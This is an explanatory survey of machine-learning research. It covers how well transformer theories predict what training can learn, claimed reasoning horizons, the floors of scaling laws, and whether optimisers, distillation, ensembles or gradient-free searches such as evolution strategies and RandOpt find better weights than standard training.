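In October 2026 Awni Altabaa, Tobias Schnabel and Kiran Tomlinson examined how well seven theories of transformers predict the results of training. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* covers 19 tasks, including majority, parity, looking up an entry by its number, binary addition, matching brackets, chained look-ups and finding paths in a graph. Each theory classifies a task as easy or hard, and the researchers proved many of the missing classifications themselves.

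They then trained a four-layer transformer on every task, with inputs of 8 to 256 items and up to 65,536 examples. A task counted as easy if at least one of five runs scored above 90% at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The last two columns below tally their results.

| Theory | A task is easy if it can be done by … | "Easy" was right | "Hard" was right |
|---|---|---|---|
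| Star-free | attention to one position at a time, with no counting in cycles | 6 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| AC0 | constant-depth circuits without majority gates | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| TC0 | constant-depth circuits with majority gates | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
| C-RASP | programs that count earlier positions | 6 of 7 | 10 of 12 |
| MPC | many machines that exchange limited messages in a few rounds | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
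| BAPO | passing little information from the start of a text to its end | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| Sensitivity | functions whose answer rarely depends on any one bit | 5 of 8 | 1 of 1 |
| All | | 47 of 83 | 34 of 40 |

Predictions of "hard" were right 85% of the time and predictions of "easy" 57%. Part of the difference arises because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard. Predicting "hard" for every task would have been right 11 times, more than the 10 correct predictions from TC0 or the 10 from MPC. The difference also arises because an "easy" prediction rests on hand-coded weights, or merely on the absence of a known obstacle, and neither guarantees that training will succeed.

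A theory can correctly predict that a task is hard but give the wrong reason. Three of the theories classify parity as hard because their models of a transformer cannot express it. In the experiments, even the training accuracy on eight-bit strings was only 50% to 59%. There are 256 such strings, and a network with one hidden layer of eight units can compute their parity. Neither the data nor a lack of suitable weights can explain a failure at that size. Altabaa and colleagues therefore suspect an optimisation barrier, which fits the sensitivity theory best.

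The other failures also look like problems of training. Small transformers could not learn to detect whether a graph contains a given edge until they were trained with a target for every edge instead of only the final answer. Accuracy on binary addition varied widely between runs and was still improving with more data at the larger sizes.

Whether a task appears hard can depend heavily on how many models researchers train. In one study of bracket matching, researchers trained models on inputs of up to 32 items and tested them on inputs of up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, with five runs each. Only one of the 135 runs produced a model that could match a single kind of bracket at every length and nesting depth. With fewer runs, the researchers would probably have recorded a failure.

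Some theories wrongly predicted that tasks would be hard for transformers because they left out part of the architecture. C-RASP gives every earlier position equal attention, so it cannot express a look-up that depends on the content of the text, and it classifies even the simplest look-up task as hard. Small transformers nevertheless learned that task and handled inputs eight times longer than any in training. Three other theories wrongly classified the majority task as hard because they assume attention to a single position, while real attention can average over the whole input.

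The researchers also tested five large language models with their reasoning switched off. On inputs of 128 items, they reliably did only two tasks, checking whether every bit is 1 and finding an edge in a graph. They failed to identify the majority bit or do simple look-ups, which small transformers had learned. A large transformer could in principle contain a copy of a small one, so the training data and the way the models split text into tokens are likelier causes than the architecture. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks on inputs of that size.

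### Is there a "Deterministic Horizon"?

Two publications from 2026 claim that architecture limits what models can do, even when they reason step by step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve language models on puzzles in which up to 16 items are in the wrong order. The model must reach a target order by swapping neighbouring items, writing down each swap and the order it produces. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it.

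Accuracy fell steadily with depth. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. For all twelve models, accuracy dropped below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31. The researchers call this depth a model's deterministic horizon. On puzzles deeper than 20, models working alone solved 17% to 42%, while models that could call a solver program solved 76% to 94%.

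The claim about architecture rests largely on a fine-tuning experiment. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length. They had reasoned that an architectural limit would keep the gain in accuracy on the deeper puzzles below 3 percentage points, while a preference for the wrong length of answer would allow a gain of at least 5. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points, within the range they expected from an architectural limit.

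A third possibility is that a model could reach suitable weights but misses them because the examples are too few or the supervision is poor, as happened with multiplication and with the addition curriculum. Training one model for three passes over 5,000 examples cannot rule this out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and state that separating capacity from a shortage of data would take larger models and datasets.

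There is also evidence that suitable weights exist. The researchers estimate that one attention layer can read about 18,000 bits in a model like GPT-4o, while the order of 16 items takes only 44 bits to specify. The puzzle can be solved simply, by repeatedly swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target. This always takes the fewest possible swaps. It is also an efficient step-by-step algorithm of the kind that hand-coded transformers can run with a chain of thought.

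Training can also find such weights, at least for simpler procedures such as the written-out parity chains in *Ceiling of a Task*. The number of states does not explain the difference between parity, which needs only two, and the puzzle, which has trillions. Guo and colleagues report horizons in the same range as the puzzle's for following a machine with as few as four states.

The horizon is better understood as an error rate. For GPT-4o, the fitted chance of a mistake is 2% per step, plus 0.1 percentage points for every step already taken. The probability of m steps without a mistake is then at most about

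exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m²)

which falls to one half at m = 22. If better training cut both error rates to a tenth, the same formula would put the horizon at about 100 steps. The rates come from measurements of trained models, so they describe the weights those models happen to have. Training seems to matter in the data as well: the smaller model o3-mini had a horizon of 31, and its larger relative o3 had 29.

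In a doctoral thesis with the same main title, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) goes further and claims to prove that no amount of training can move the ceiling. The thesis uses different tasks (addition, checking proofs and finding a route on a grid) and arrives at a different formula. Doubling a model's width raises the horizon by about 41% according to the conference paper but by about 4% according to the thesis, where the number of layers also matters. If the ceiling followed from the architecture alone, it should not depend so much on the choice of tasks.

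The theorem in the thesis also depends on training through one of its constants. It assumes that small errors in attention amplify one another, and it derives a maximum number of steps proportional to

(1/ε₀) ln(1/(2ε₀))

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start. Guo notes that this constant varies with the training data, and describes the horizon as "a capacity phenomenon, not an expressivity impossibility". The formula puts no fixed ceiling on the number of steps, because the expression grows without limit as ε₀ approaches zero. Reducing ε₀ from 2% to 0.2% would lengthen the horizon about seventeenfold without any change to the architecture.

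## How much better could the weights of a large trained model be?

A network trained to add or multiply can reach a perfect score, so its errors show how far its weights are from ideal. Nobody knows how low a language model's loss would be with ideal weights, so researchers estimate the minimum by extrapolating from many training runs. They can then test this estimate by checking whether other training methods reach a lower loss on the same data.

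### The scaling law and its floor

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to plan a model called Chinchilla, and to fit the formula now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, the average of ln(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2 means a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. The size term A/N^α shrinks as the model grows, and the data term B/D^β shrinks as the data grow, but E remains however large both become.

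Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of these runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 7 billion weights, this gives the following losses.

| Training tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion | 1.817 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.17 |
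| 15 trillion | 1.817 | 0.182 | 0.032 | 2.03 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 0.182 | 0 | 2.00 |

At 15 trillion tokens the model's loss is only 0.03 above its floor of 2.00, but this doesn't show that its weights are nearly ideal, because the floor is specific to one training recipe. The size term resembles the approximation error, which is the loss due to a limited architecture, but it was fitted to runs whose weights were all found by gradient descent. If training misses better weights however much data it gets, the resulting loss is included in E or the size term.

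No weights can bring the loss below the entropy of the next token given the text before it, as in the rain forecast example. By an identity in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), any loss above this entropy measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If E were the entropy, no weights could lower the loss of the model in the second row by more than 0.21.

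However, the fitted E may not be the entropy. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used about 700 training runs to estimate E for different mixtures of training text. Nearly every mixture that included model-generated text had a lower E than ordinary web text alone. The entropy of a test text cannot depend on the model's training data, so at least some of these values of E must be higher than the entropy.

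Even for one recipe, the floor, E, is hard to estimate precisely. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit had a lower E than the refit, partly because their fitting program stopped before it found the best constants. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the smaller runs again and got a higher E. The last column below is E plus the size term for 7 billion weights.

| Fit to the Chinchilla runs | E | Floor for 7 billion weights |
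|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.88 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, errors in log loss | 1.89 | 2.07 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, errors in loss | 1.91 | 2.08 |

The spread of 0.2 is larger than the improvement from a hundred times as much data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for constants that fit four published sets of runs, including this one, at least as well as the standard procedure's result. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set, the computation needed for a given loss differed between curves by factors of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of larger runs poorly, and does worse as the gap in computation widens. Leaving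 E out does not help. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), doing so for a family of six models changed the fitted exponent by a factor of nearly two.

The more recent *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) estimates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text by extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models. The best of those models, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638, and the base model of DeepSeek's V4-Pro had 0.682. On this estimate, the best released model's loss could fall by about 7%. But this floor, too, is extrapolated from models trained with known methods, so a new method could go below it.

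### Lower losses from the same data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard recipe, more passes over the text or more weights helped only up to a point. The networks then began to overfit, matching the training text more closely while getting worse on new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

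Much of the problem was a setting called weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. The best value for the largest models was about thirty times the usual one. When weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes over the data were tuned together, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

The researchers then trained several networks of the same size from different random starts and averaged their outputs. The networks in such an ensemble make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million weights each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

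| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | Measured |
| Tuned weight decay, one network of unlimited size | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of networks with 300 million weights | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of networks of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

Going from 3.75 to 3.17 raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 2.4% to 4.2%. The standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match this. The largest ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five networks with 1.4 billion weights each, was worth 3.75 times as much text. (These losses are not comparable with the Chinchilla ones, because the texts and tokens are different.)

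Many weight settings fit the training text, and the standard recipe found ones that worked less well on new text. The data did not limit its loss to 3.75, since the text was the same throughout. The cause was also not a failure to minimise the training loss, since the overfitted networks matched the training text too closely.

Two hundred million tokens is very little next to the 33 trillion used for V4-Pro. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar advantage. However, when they extrapolated each recipe to unlimited text, the three estimated loss floors were close together, between 1.89 and 1.96. If the floors are equal, the better recipes need less data but would not reach a lower loss with unlimited text.

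The method also improved an existing model with three billion weights. Kim and colleagues trained the model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged its scores on three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.3% |
| Original settings | 4 billion tokens | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 4 billion tokens | 35.8% |
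| The same, ensemble of eight | 4 billion tokens | 40.6% |
| Original settings | 73 billion tokens | 39.2% |

The network and the text stayed the same between 30.6% and 35.8%, so the improvement came from better weights for the same model. The ensemble is not the same model, because it has eight times as many weights.

The Slowrun benchmark, described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), fixes the training data at 100 million tokens and leaves computation almost unlimited. Simply repeating the text for up to four passes is nearly as good as training on new text, but the gains fade quickly after that. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) instead raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles, saved a copy of the network at the end of each cycle, and trained each new copy partly to imitate the previous one. With 256 passes in total, the combined copies reached a loss of 3.003, compared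 with 3.048 for eight networks trained separately. After 960 passes, the loss was 2.987. The researchers estimate that the benchmark's baseline would need about 12.9 times as much data to match this. But the 256-pass result combines 128 copies with 1.8 billion weights each, so most of the improvement could come from predicting with more weights.

Training on text generated by other models lowers the estimated limit further, reducing the loss of an unlimited ensemble by at least 0.12 in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). Generated text can carry information from the generator's training data, so this result is weaker evidence that better weights could have been learned from the original text.

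### Smaller models that match larger ones

If newer models do as well as older ones with fewer weights, the older ones probably did not use their weights fully. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a quantity they call capability density:

density = (weights a reference model would need for the same score) / (weights the model has)

"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's density as the number of weights a reference model would need to match its test scores, divided by the number the model actually has. The paper estimates the first number from two curves, one relating size to loss in small reference models and the other relating loss to test scores in released models. Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in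 February 2024, matched or beat a model from the previous September that had about three times as many weights.

Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports an updated doubling time for density of 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, density would have grown about 170-fold over the 26 months. A model with 7 billion weights in April 2025 would match one with 1.2 trillion weights built to the best standard of February 2023.

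The figure does not show that training methods alone got 170 times better, because the reference curve assumes a trillion training tokens and many newer models train on far more. In Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model with 7 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 19 billion weights and a trillion tokens, so the smaller model's density would be 2.7 with no change in method. The reference models also had at most 0.8 billion weights, so the comparison with large models is an extrapolation.

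The choice of tests matters even more, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on it. Newer models may have trained on text that resembles these well-known tests, which would raise their scores more than their general ability. Li also found a flat trend on obscure facts, which is hard to reconcile with a general law because a doubling every 3.5 months should have raised those scores by about 1.3 percentage points a month. This result limits the densing law to skills that better training can compress, although Li considers the law falsified.

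It would help to know how much of the progress came from data, how much from architecture and how much from training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to divide it up for an earlier period, in terms of computation rather than weights. One influential estimate was that better methods had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360:

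- 352 from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers,
- 3.7 from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data,
- about 2.6 from the other changes they counted, including mixtures of experts.

Most of this gain comes from a change of architecture, so it does not show how much better an LSTM's weights could have been. The choice of optimiser contributed a factor of less than two. Estimates from other work of a factor of up to 3 for better data were considered too uncertain to include. The factors for the largest changes are extrapolated from networks with fewer than 30 million weights. The gains also overlap. In one test, multiplying the gains from separate improvements gave 21.7, but using the improvements together gave only 7.9.

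*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a more recent test that changed the data first, then the architecture, then settings such as the learning rate, keeping each earlier change in place. The new data alone improved all 13 reported scores, so better data can improve the weights of an unchanged architecture. However, the improvement measured from each change in such a test depends partly on the order of the changes.

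### Reaching the same loss sooner

A better optimiser might reach a given loss in fewer steps, or reach a loss that the old one never would. Most studies measure the steps or tokens saved.

The usual baseline is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It adjusts the step for each weight separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP treat the weights of a layer as a matrix. Muon, for instance, changes the gradient matrix so that the step is about equally long in all of the matrix's directions, instead of mostly following the steepest ones. Developers of these newer optimisers have often claimed that their methods need half as many tokens as AdamW.

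Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that the AdamW baseline was badly tuned. For a model with 100 million weights, they made AdamW twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe. They then carefully tuned eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. To compute each speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss for different amounts of data and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimiser's loss. If Muon needs 100 billion tokens where AdamW would need 130 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

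No optimiser had a speed-up above 1.4, and the speed-up of the best ones fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, Muon averaged 67.0% on a set of tests and AdamW averaged 67.2%. Extrapolating to 7 billion weights, Wen and colleagues expected Muon to do slightly worse than AdamW when trained on about 20 tokens per weight.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute such declines to settings that do not suit larger models. They derived rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay with the width and depth of a network. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. Without them, the advantage soon disappeared. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) also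 finds an advantage for Muon, equivalent to training on 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens, that stayed roughly constant as training got longer. DeepSeek's choice of Muon for V4-Pro suggests that it works at a much larger scale too, though that is not a controlled comparison.

A speed-up of 1.4 lowers the loss only slightly. In Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, it is equivalent to multiplying D by 1.4. For the model with 7 billion weights, that lowers the loss by 0.02 at 140 billion tokens and by 0.004 at 15 trillion, and the floor stays at 2.00. Conversely, Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% change in the loss can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated computation. Small errors in tuning can therefore create or hide a large speed-up.

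### How much would ideal steps help?

AdamW, Muon and SOAP all roughly account for the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes. Suppose the loss is ½(100x² + y²). With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent brings x to its best value in one step but moves y only 1% of the way. If the step for each weight is instead its slope divided by its curvature, which is 100 for x and 1 for y, both reach their best values in one step. In a real network the weights interact, so the curvature is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. For 150 million weights that is over 10^16 entries, too many to store.

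Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, took such steps without storing the matrix. At each step they replaced the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one. They then used Muon to minimise the simplified loss and moved the real weights towards the result. This method, called Gauss–Newton, leaves out the curvature of the network itself.

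Using batches of 240 million tokens, a method that accounted for curvature within and between layers trained a model with 150 million weights to a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, while SOAP took 292. A version that ignored interactions between layers needed 78 steps, so most of the benefit came from curvature within layers. But the 54 steps still used about 13 billion tokens in total.

But when every method got the same 3 billion tokens, Gauss–Newton and SOAP ended with similar losses for batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss–Newton was clearly better only for larger batches. Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps of 120 million tokens each. AdamW reached a lower loss of 3.4 with the same amount of data in ordinary batches of 1.2 million tokens.

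More accurate steps can thus save a lot of time for someone with enough machines to process huge batches in parallel. The experiment gives no evidence that they lead to a lower loss, but such evidence was unlikely because Abreu and colleagues treat ordinary Muon with small batches as the best result their method could achieve. They suspect that their inner minimisation was incomplete, so exact steps might do somewhat better.

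### Copying a better network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If a student performs better than the same network trained directly on the data, direct training must have failed to find better weights.

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones that recognised speech sounds and small images. The shallow networks reached accuracies that only deep networks had reached before, in some cases with no more weights than the networks they imitated. Ba and Caruana concluded that depth may make learning easier without always being necessary.

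The conclusion held up less well for images. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) tested students with about as many weights as their teachers on the same set of small images. The students could not reach high accuracy without several convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image. This suggests that the shallow architecture is limited, but the students were trained by gradient descent, which could have missed good weights.

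A student with the same architecture as its teacher can match it exactly, because the teacher's own weights would be a perfect solution. Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that even such students often make quite different predictions from their teachers, and identified optimisation as a main reason. Training therefore fails to find weights that are known to exist, even when the student can learn from the teacher's complete outputs.

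But the weights that training misses in this way are not necessarily better. When Stanton and colleagues added generated images to the distillation data, students matched their teachers more closely but became less accurate on new images. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise finds that how closely a student language model agrees with its teacher is only weakly linked to how well it performs.

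Kim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that better weights existed. They trained eight networks, each with 300 million weights, on the 200 million tokens and used the ensemble as a teacher to generate new text. They then trained a single network of the same size from scratch on the real and generated text together.

| Predictor | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best network trained directly | 300 million | 3.57 |
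| Ensemble of eight | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |
| Student of the ensemble | 300 million | 3.36 |

The student has the same architecture and size as the directly trained network, and all its information comes from the same 200 million tokens. A network of that size can therefore have a loss of 3.36, which is 0.21 lower than carefully tuned direct training achieved. A student of a single such network, rather than an ensemble, also beat its teacher and came close to 3.43. The generated text adds no information about language, but it evidently makes some patterns in the original text easier to learn.

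One explanation is that a student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start, and so acts like a small ensemble. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* supports this, since the limit for ensembles of such students was no lower than the limit for ordinary ensembles.

The advantage seems to depend on data being scarce. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that students do not reach a lower loss than directly trained networks when both have enough data or computation. Distillation is worthwhile only up to a certain amount of training, which depends on the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. The gap of 0.21 at 200 million tokens therefore cannot be used to estimate the gap at 33 trillion.

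That result also does not prove that the weights of well-trained models are close to ideal. Both methods use gradient descent, so they could reach the same loss because they miss the same better weights.

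## Do other ways of searching find weights that gradient descent does not?

A search that doesn't follow the gradient might find good weights that every gradient method misses. From a random start, such searches have worked only on very small problems, where they usually found worse weights than gradient descent. They do much better when they start close to a model that gradient descent has already trained.

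### The size of the search

Suppose a network works only if every weight has the right sign. With 10 weights, one random guess in 1,024 gets all the signs right. With 100 weights, about one in 10^30 does, and a computer testing a billion guesses per second would need about 40 trillion years to find it.

The gradient gives a direction for every weight at once, and computing it takes only a few times as long as running the network. If the loss falls whenever a single weight moves towards its correct sign, one gradient gives the right direction for all 100 weights. When the target is an unknown parity, the loss has almost no such slope, so this advantage disappears.

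Real networks have many good weight settings, so guessing is more likely to work than in this example, but the chance is still far too small. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights. They estimated a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained model. Their method tends to underestimate such chances, and other settings would predict text equally well, but no plausible correction would make guessing feasible.

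### Random sampling compared with training

Besides being fast, gradient descent may favour weight settings that generalise over others that also fit the training data. According to the rival "volume hypothesis", settings that generalise well make up most of those that fit the data, so any method that finds a fit is likely to find one that generalises.

In *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues searched for weights without gradient descent, using a method they call guess and check. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, and kept a network only if it classified all its training images correctly. The networks had over 10,000 weights, and the training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes. On 10,000 new images, the guessed networks did about as well as networks trained by gradient descent that had a similar loss, adjusted for the size of the weights.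 When the networks were not matched by loss, the trained ones did much better.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity between guessing and gradient descent to poor starting weights for gradient descent. Starting weights between −1 and 1 make the outputs large, so once all the training images are classified correctly, the loss is tiny and training almost stops. With 16 training images of zeros and sevens, gradient descent from this start reached 83.6% accuracy on new images, against 82.8% for guessing. From a standard start with smaller weights, it reached 96.3%. Smaller weights did not improve guessing, because rescaling a layer of such a network doesn't change its classifications. Gradient descent also improved almost every guessed network it started from, although those networks already fitted the training images perfectly.

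They also found that gradient descent, when given only a few images, missed better weights that existed. Their narrowest network generalised well after training on 400 images, but they leave open whether another optimiser could find such weights from fewer images. This may be impossible, since many different solutions can fit a few images.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) used much more data in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* and reached a conclusion closer to the volume hypothesis. They trained a network up to a million times on the same 10,000 images to separate even from odd handwritten digits, and recorded how each trained copy labelled 100 test images. Of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings, a few tens accounted for 90% of the results. Random sampling tended to produce the same labellings, and its average error was 1.61%, slightly below the 1.88% for gradient descent.

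However, Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead of drawing random weights until some fitted 10,000 images, which would have been impossible. A Gaussian process is a formula for the behaviour of random networks that is exact only for infinitely wide layers, and Peleg and Hein object that it does not apply to practical networks.

The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1. Their program flipped a few weights at a time, rather than guessing a whole new set, and favored combinations of training and test accuracy that it had visited less often. This let it reach very rare networks and estimate how many networks have each combination. The results for one network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes are typical.

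| Training images | Accuracy of a typical random network that fits them | Accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Gradient descent did better in all 36 comparisons, which covered three networks, two sets of images, three amounts of data and two batch sizes. In every series its advantage was smaller at 600 images than at 30. Even at this scale, the longest run took 645 hours. Plain guessing would be infeasible, since the probability that random labels for 600 images in ten classes are all correct is 10^(−600).

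A theorem in *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) explains why random solutions can generalise. Suppose a network with layers of 10 units is enough for the task, and the network in use has layers of 1,000. The extra units can compute almost anything as long as they don't affect the 10 useful ones or the output. Only about 1% of the weights then need particular values, so settings of this kind take up far more of the space of possible weights than settings that merely memorise the data. If the small network has width w and depth d and the large one has width W and depth D, random weights that fit n examples have an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Madhow and Wang note that nobody could find weights this way in practice. The volume hypothesis can also fail in simple models. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, for networks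 that multiply matrices, guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider.

### Lottery tickets

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained image networks, deleted the smallest weights, and reset the remaining ones to their original random values. When retrained, these smaller networks, often less than a fifth of the original size, could reach about the same accuracy as the full ones. Frankle and Carbin called them "winning lottery tickets". With new random values, the same smaller networks learned more slowly and did worse. To find a winning ticket, Frankle and Carbin first had to train the whole network, usually several times.

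A stronger version needs no training of the weights. In 2020 Eran Malach and colleagues proved that a large enough random network contains a smaller one that computes nearly the same function as any given target network, so deleting the other connections is enough. Ankit Pensia and colleagues showed in the same year that the random network need not be much wider than the target, because sums of subsets of random weights can approximate a target weight very closely. For example, twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, and at least one will usually add up to within 0.00001 of a target weight of 0.5.

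This proves that good weights exist in the random network, but a network with P weights has 2^P possible subsets of connections. Finding a good subset is as hard in the worst case as finding good weights. An efficient method that always found the right subset could learn to predict the AES cipher, given enough examples. In practice, researchers again use gradients. In 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues gave every connection a score, adjusted the scores by gradient descent and kept the highest-scoring connections. Inside a large random network, they found a smaller one that classified photographs as well as a standard trained network.

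### Searching near a pretrained model

Language models first learn to predict text, which is called pretraining, and developers then adapt them to particular tasks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this second step without computing gradients, for all the weights of models with billions of them. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a model, adds a small random change to the weights of each, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the model by

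step × average of (score of a copy × change made to that copy)

after subtracting the average score. Changes that helped therefore count positively and changes that hurt count negatively. With enough copies, the result points roughly along the gradient of the score, so this is still a noisy form of uphill climbing. It has the advantage of needing only scores, which need not vary smoothly with the weights.

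The noise does not overwhelm the signal even with billions of weights, probably because only a few directions in weight space matter for the task. A random change moves the model about equally far along any one of these directions, however many weights there are. Movement in the other directions does little harm if the score hardly depends on it. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) cites evidence that training on rewards can work with 100 to 1,000 times fewer adjustable numbers than training on worked examples.

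In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) dropped even the repeated steps. They added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and measured how often this improved the score on a task. Among models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the noise helped more often in larger ones. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, and they describe the weights around a large model as a "thicket" of specialists.

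RandOpt tests up to 5,000 random changes to a model's weights, keeps the best 50 changed copies and combines their answers by vote. For models with up to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat evolution strategies and standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation. It barely helped networks without pretraining, and did not help a pretrained model with 0.1 billion weights. In a toy version with curves instead of text, thickets appeared after pretraining on several types of curve but not after pretraining on straight lines alone, which suggests that variety in the pretraining data is important.

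Many of the gains are superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with three billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points from putting its answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then obtained similar improvements without changing any weights. They gave each "copy" a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, and selected and combined the copies as before. They also had the unchanged model answer each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling and took the most common answer.

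| Task | Unchanged model, one answer | Random weight changes, vote | Random token preferences, vote | Ordinary sampling, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a number by arithmetic) | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from voting, and the weights around the model need not contain any individual network that is better. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) looked for such networks on GSM8K. It made 300 randomly changed copies of each model, kept the 20 with the highest scores and tested those on new questions. For 12 of 18 models, some of the selected copies still beat the original, but on average only a fifth did. The others had probably been lucky on the questions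 used for selection.

Gan and Isola trained one model to imitate their 50 voters, which showed that better single networks exist, although the imitation step uses gradient descent. On GSM8K, a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the vote's 76.4%. The project's *Iterative RandOpt* repeats the guessing and imitation, and reports 92.9% for a single model with seven billion weights, more than reinforcement learning achieved with the same computation.

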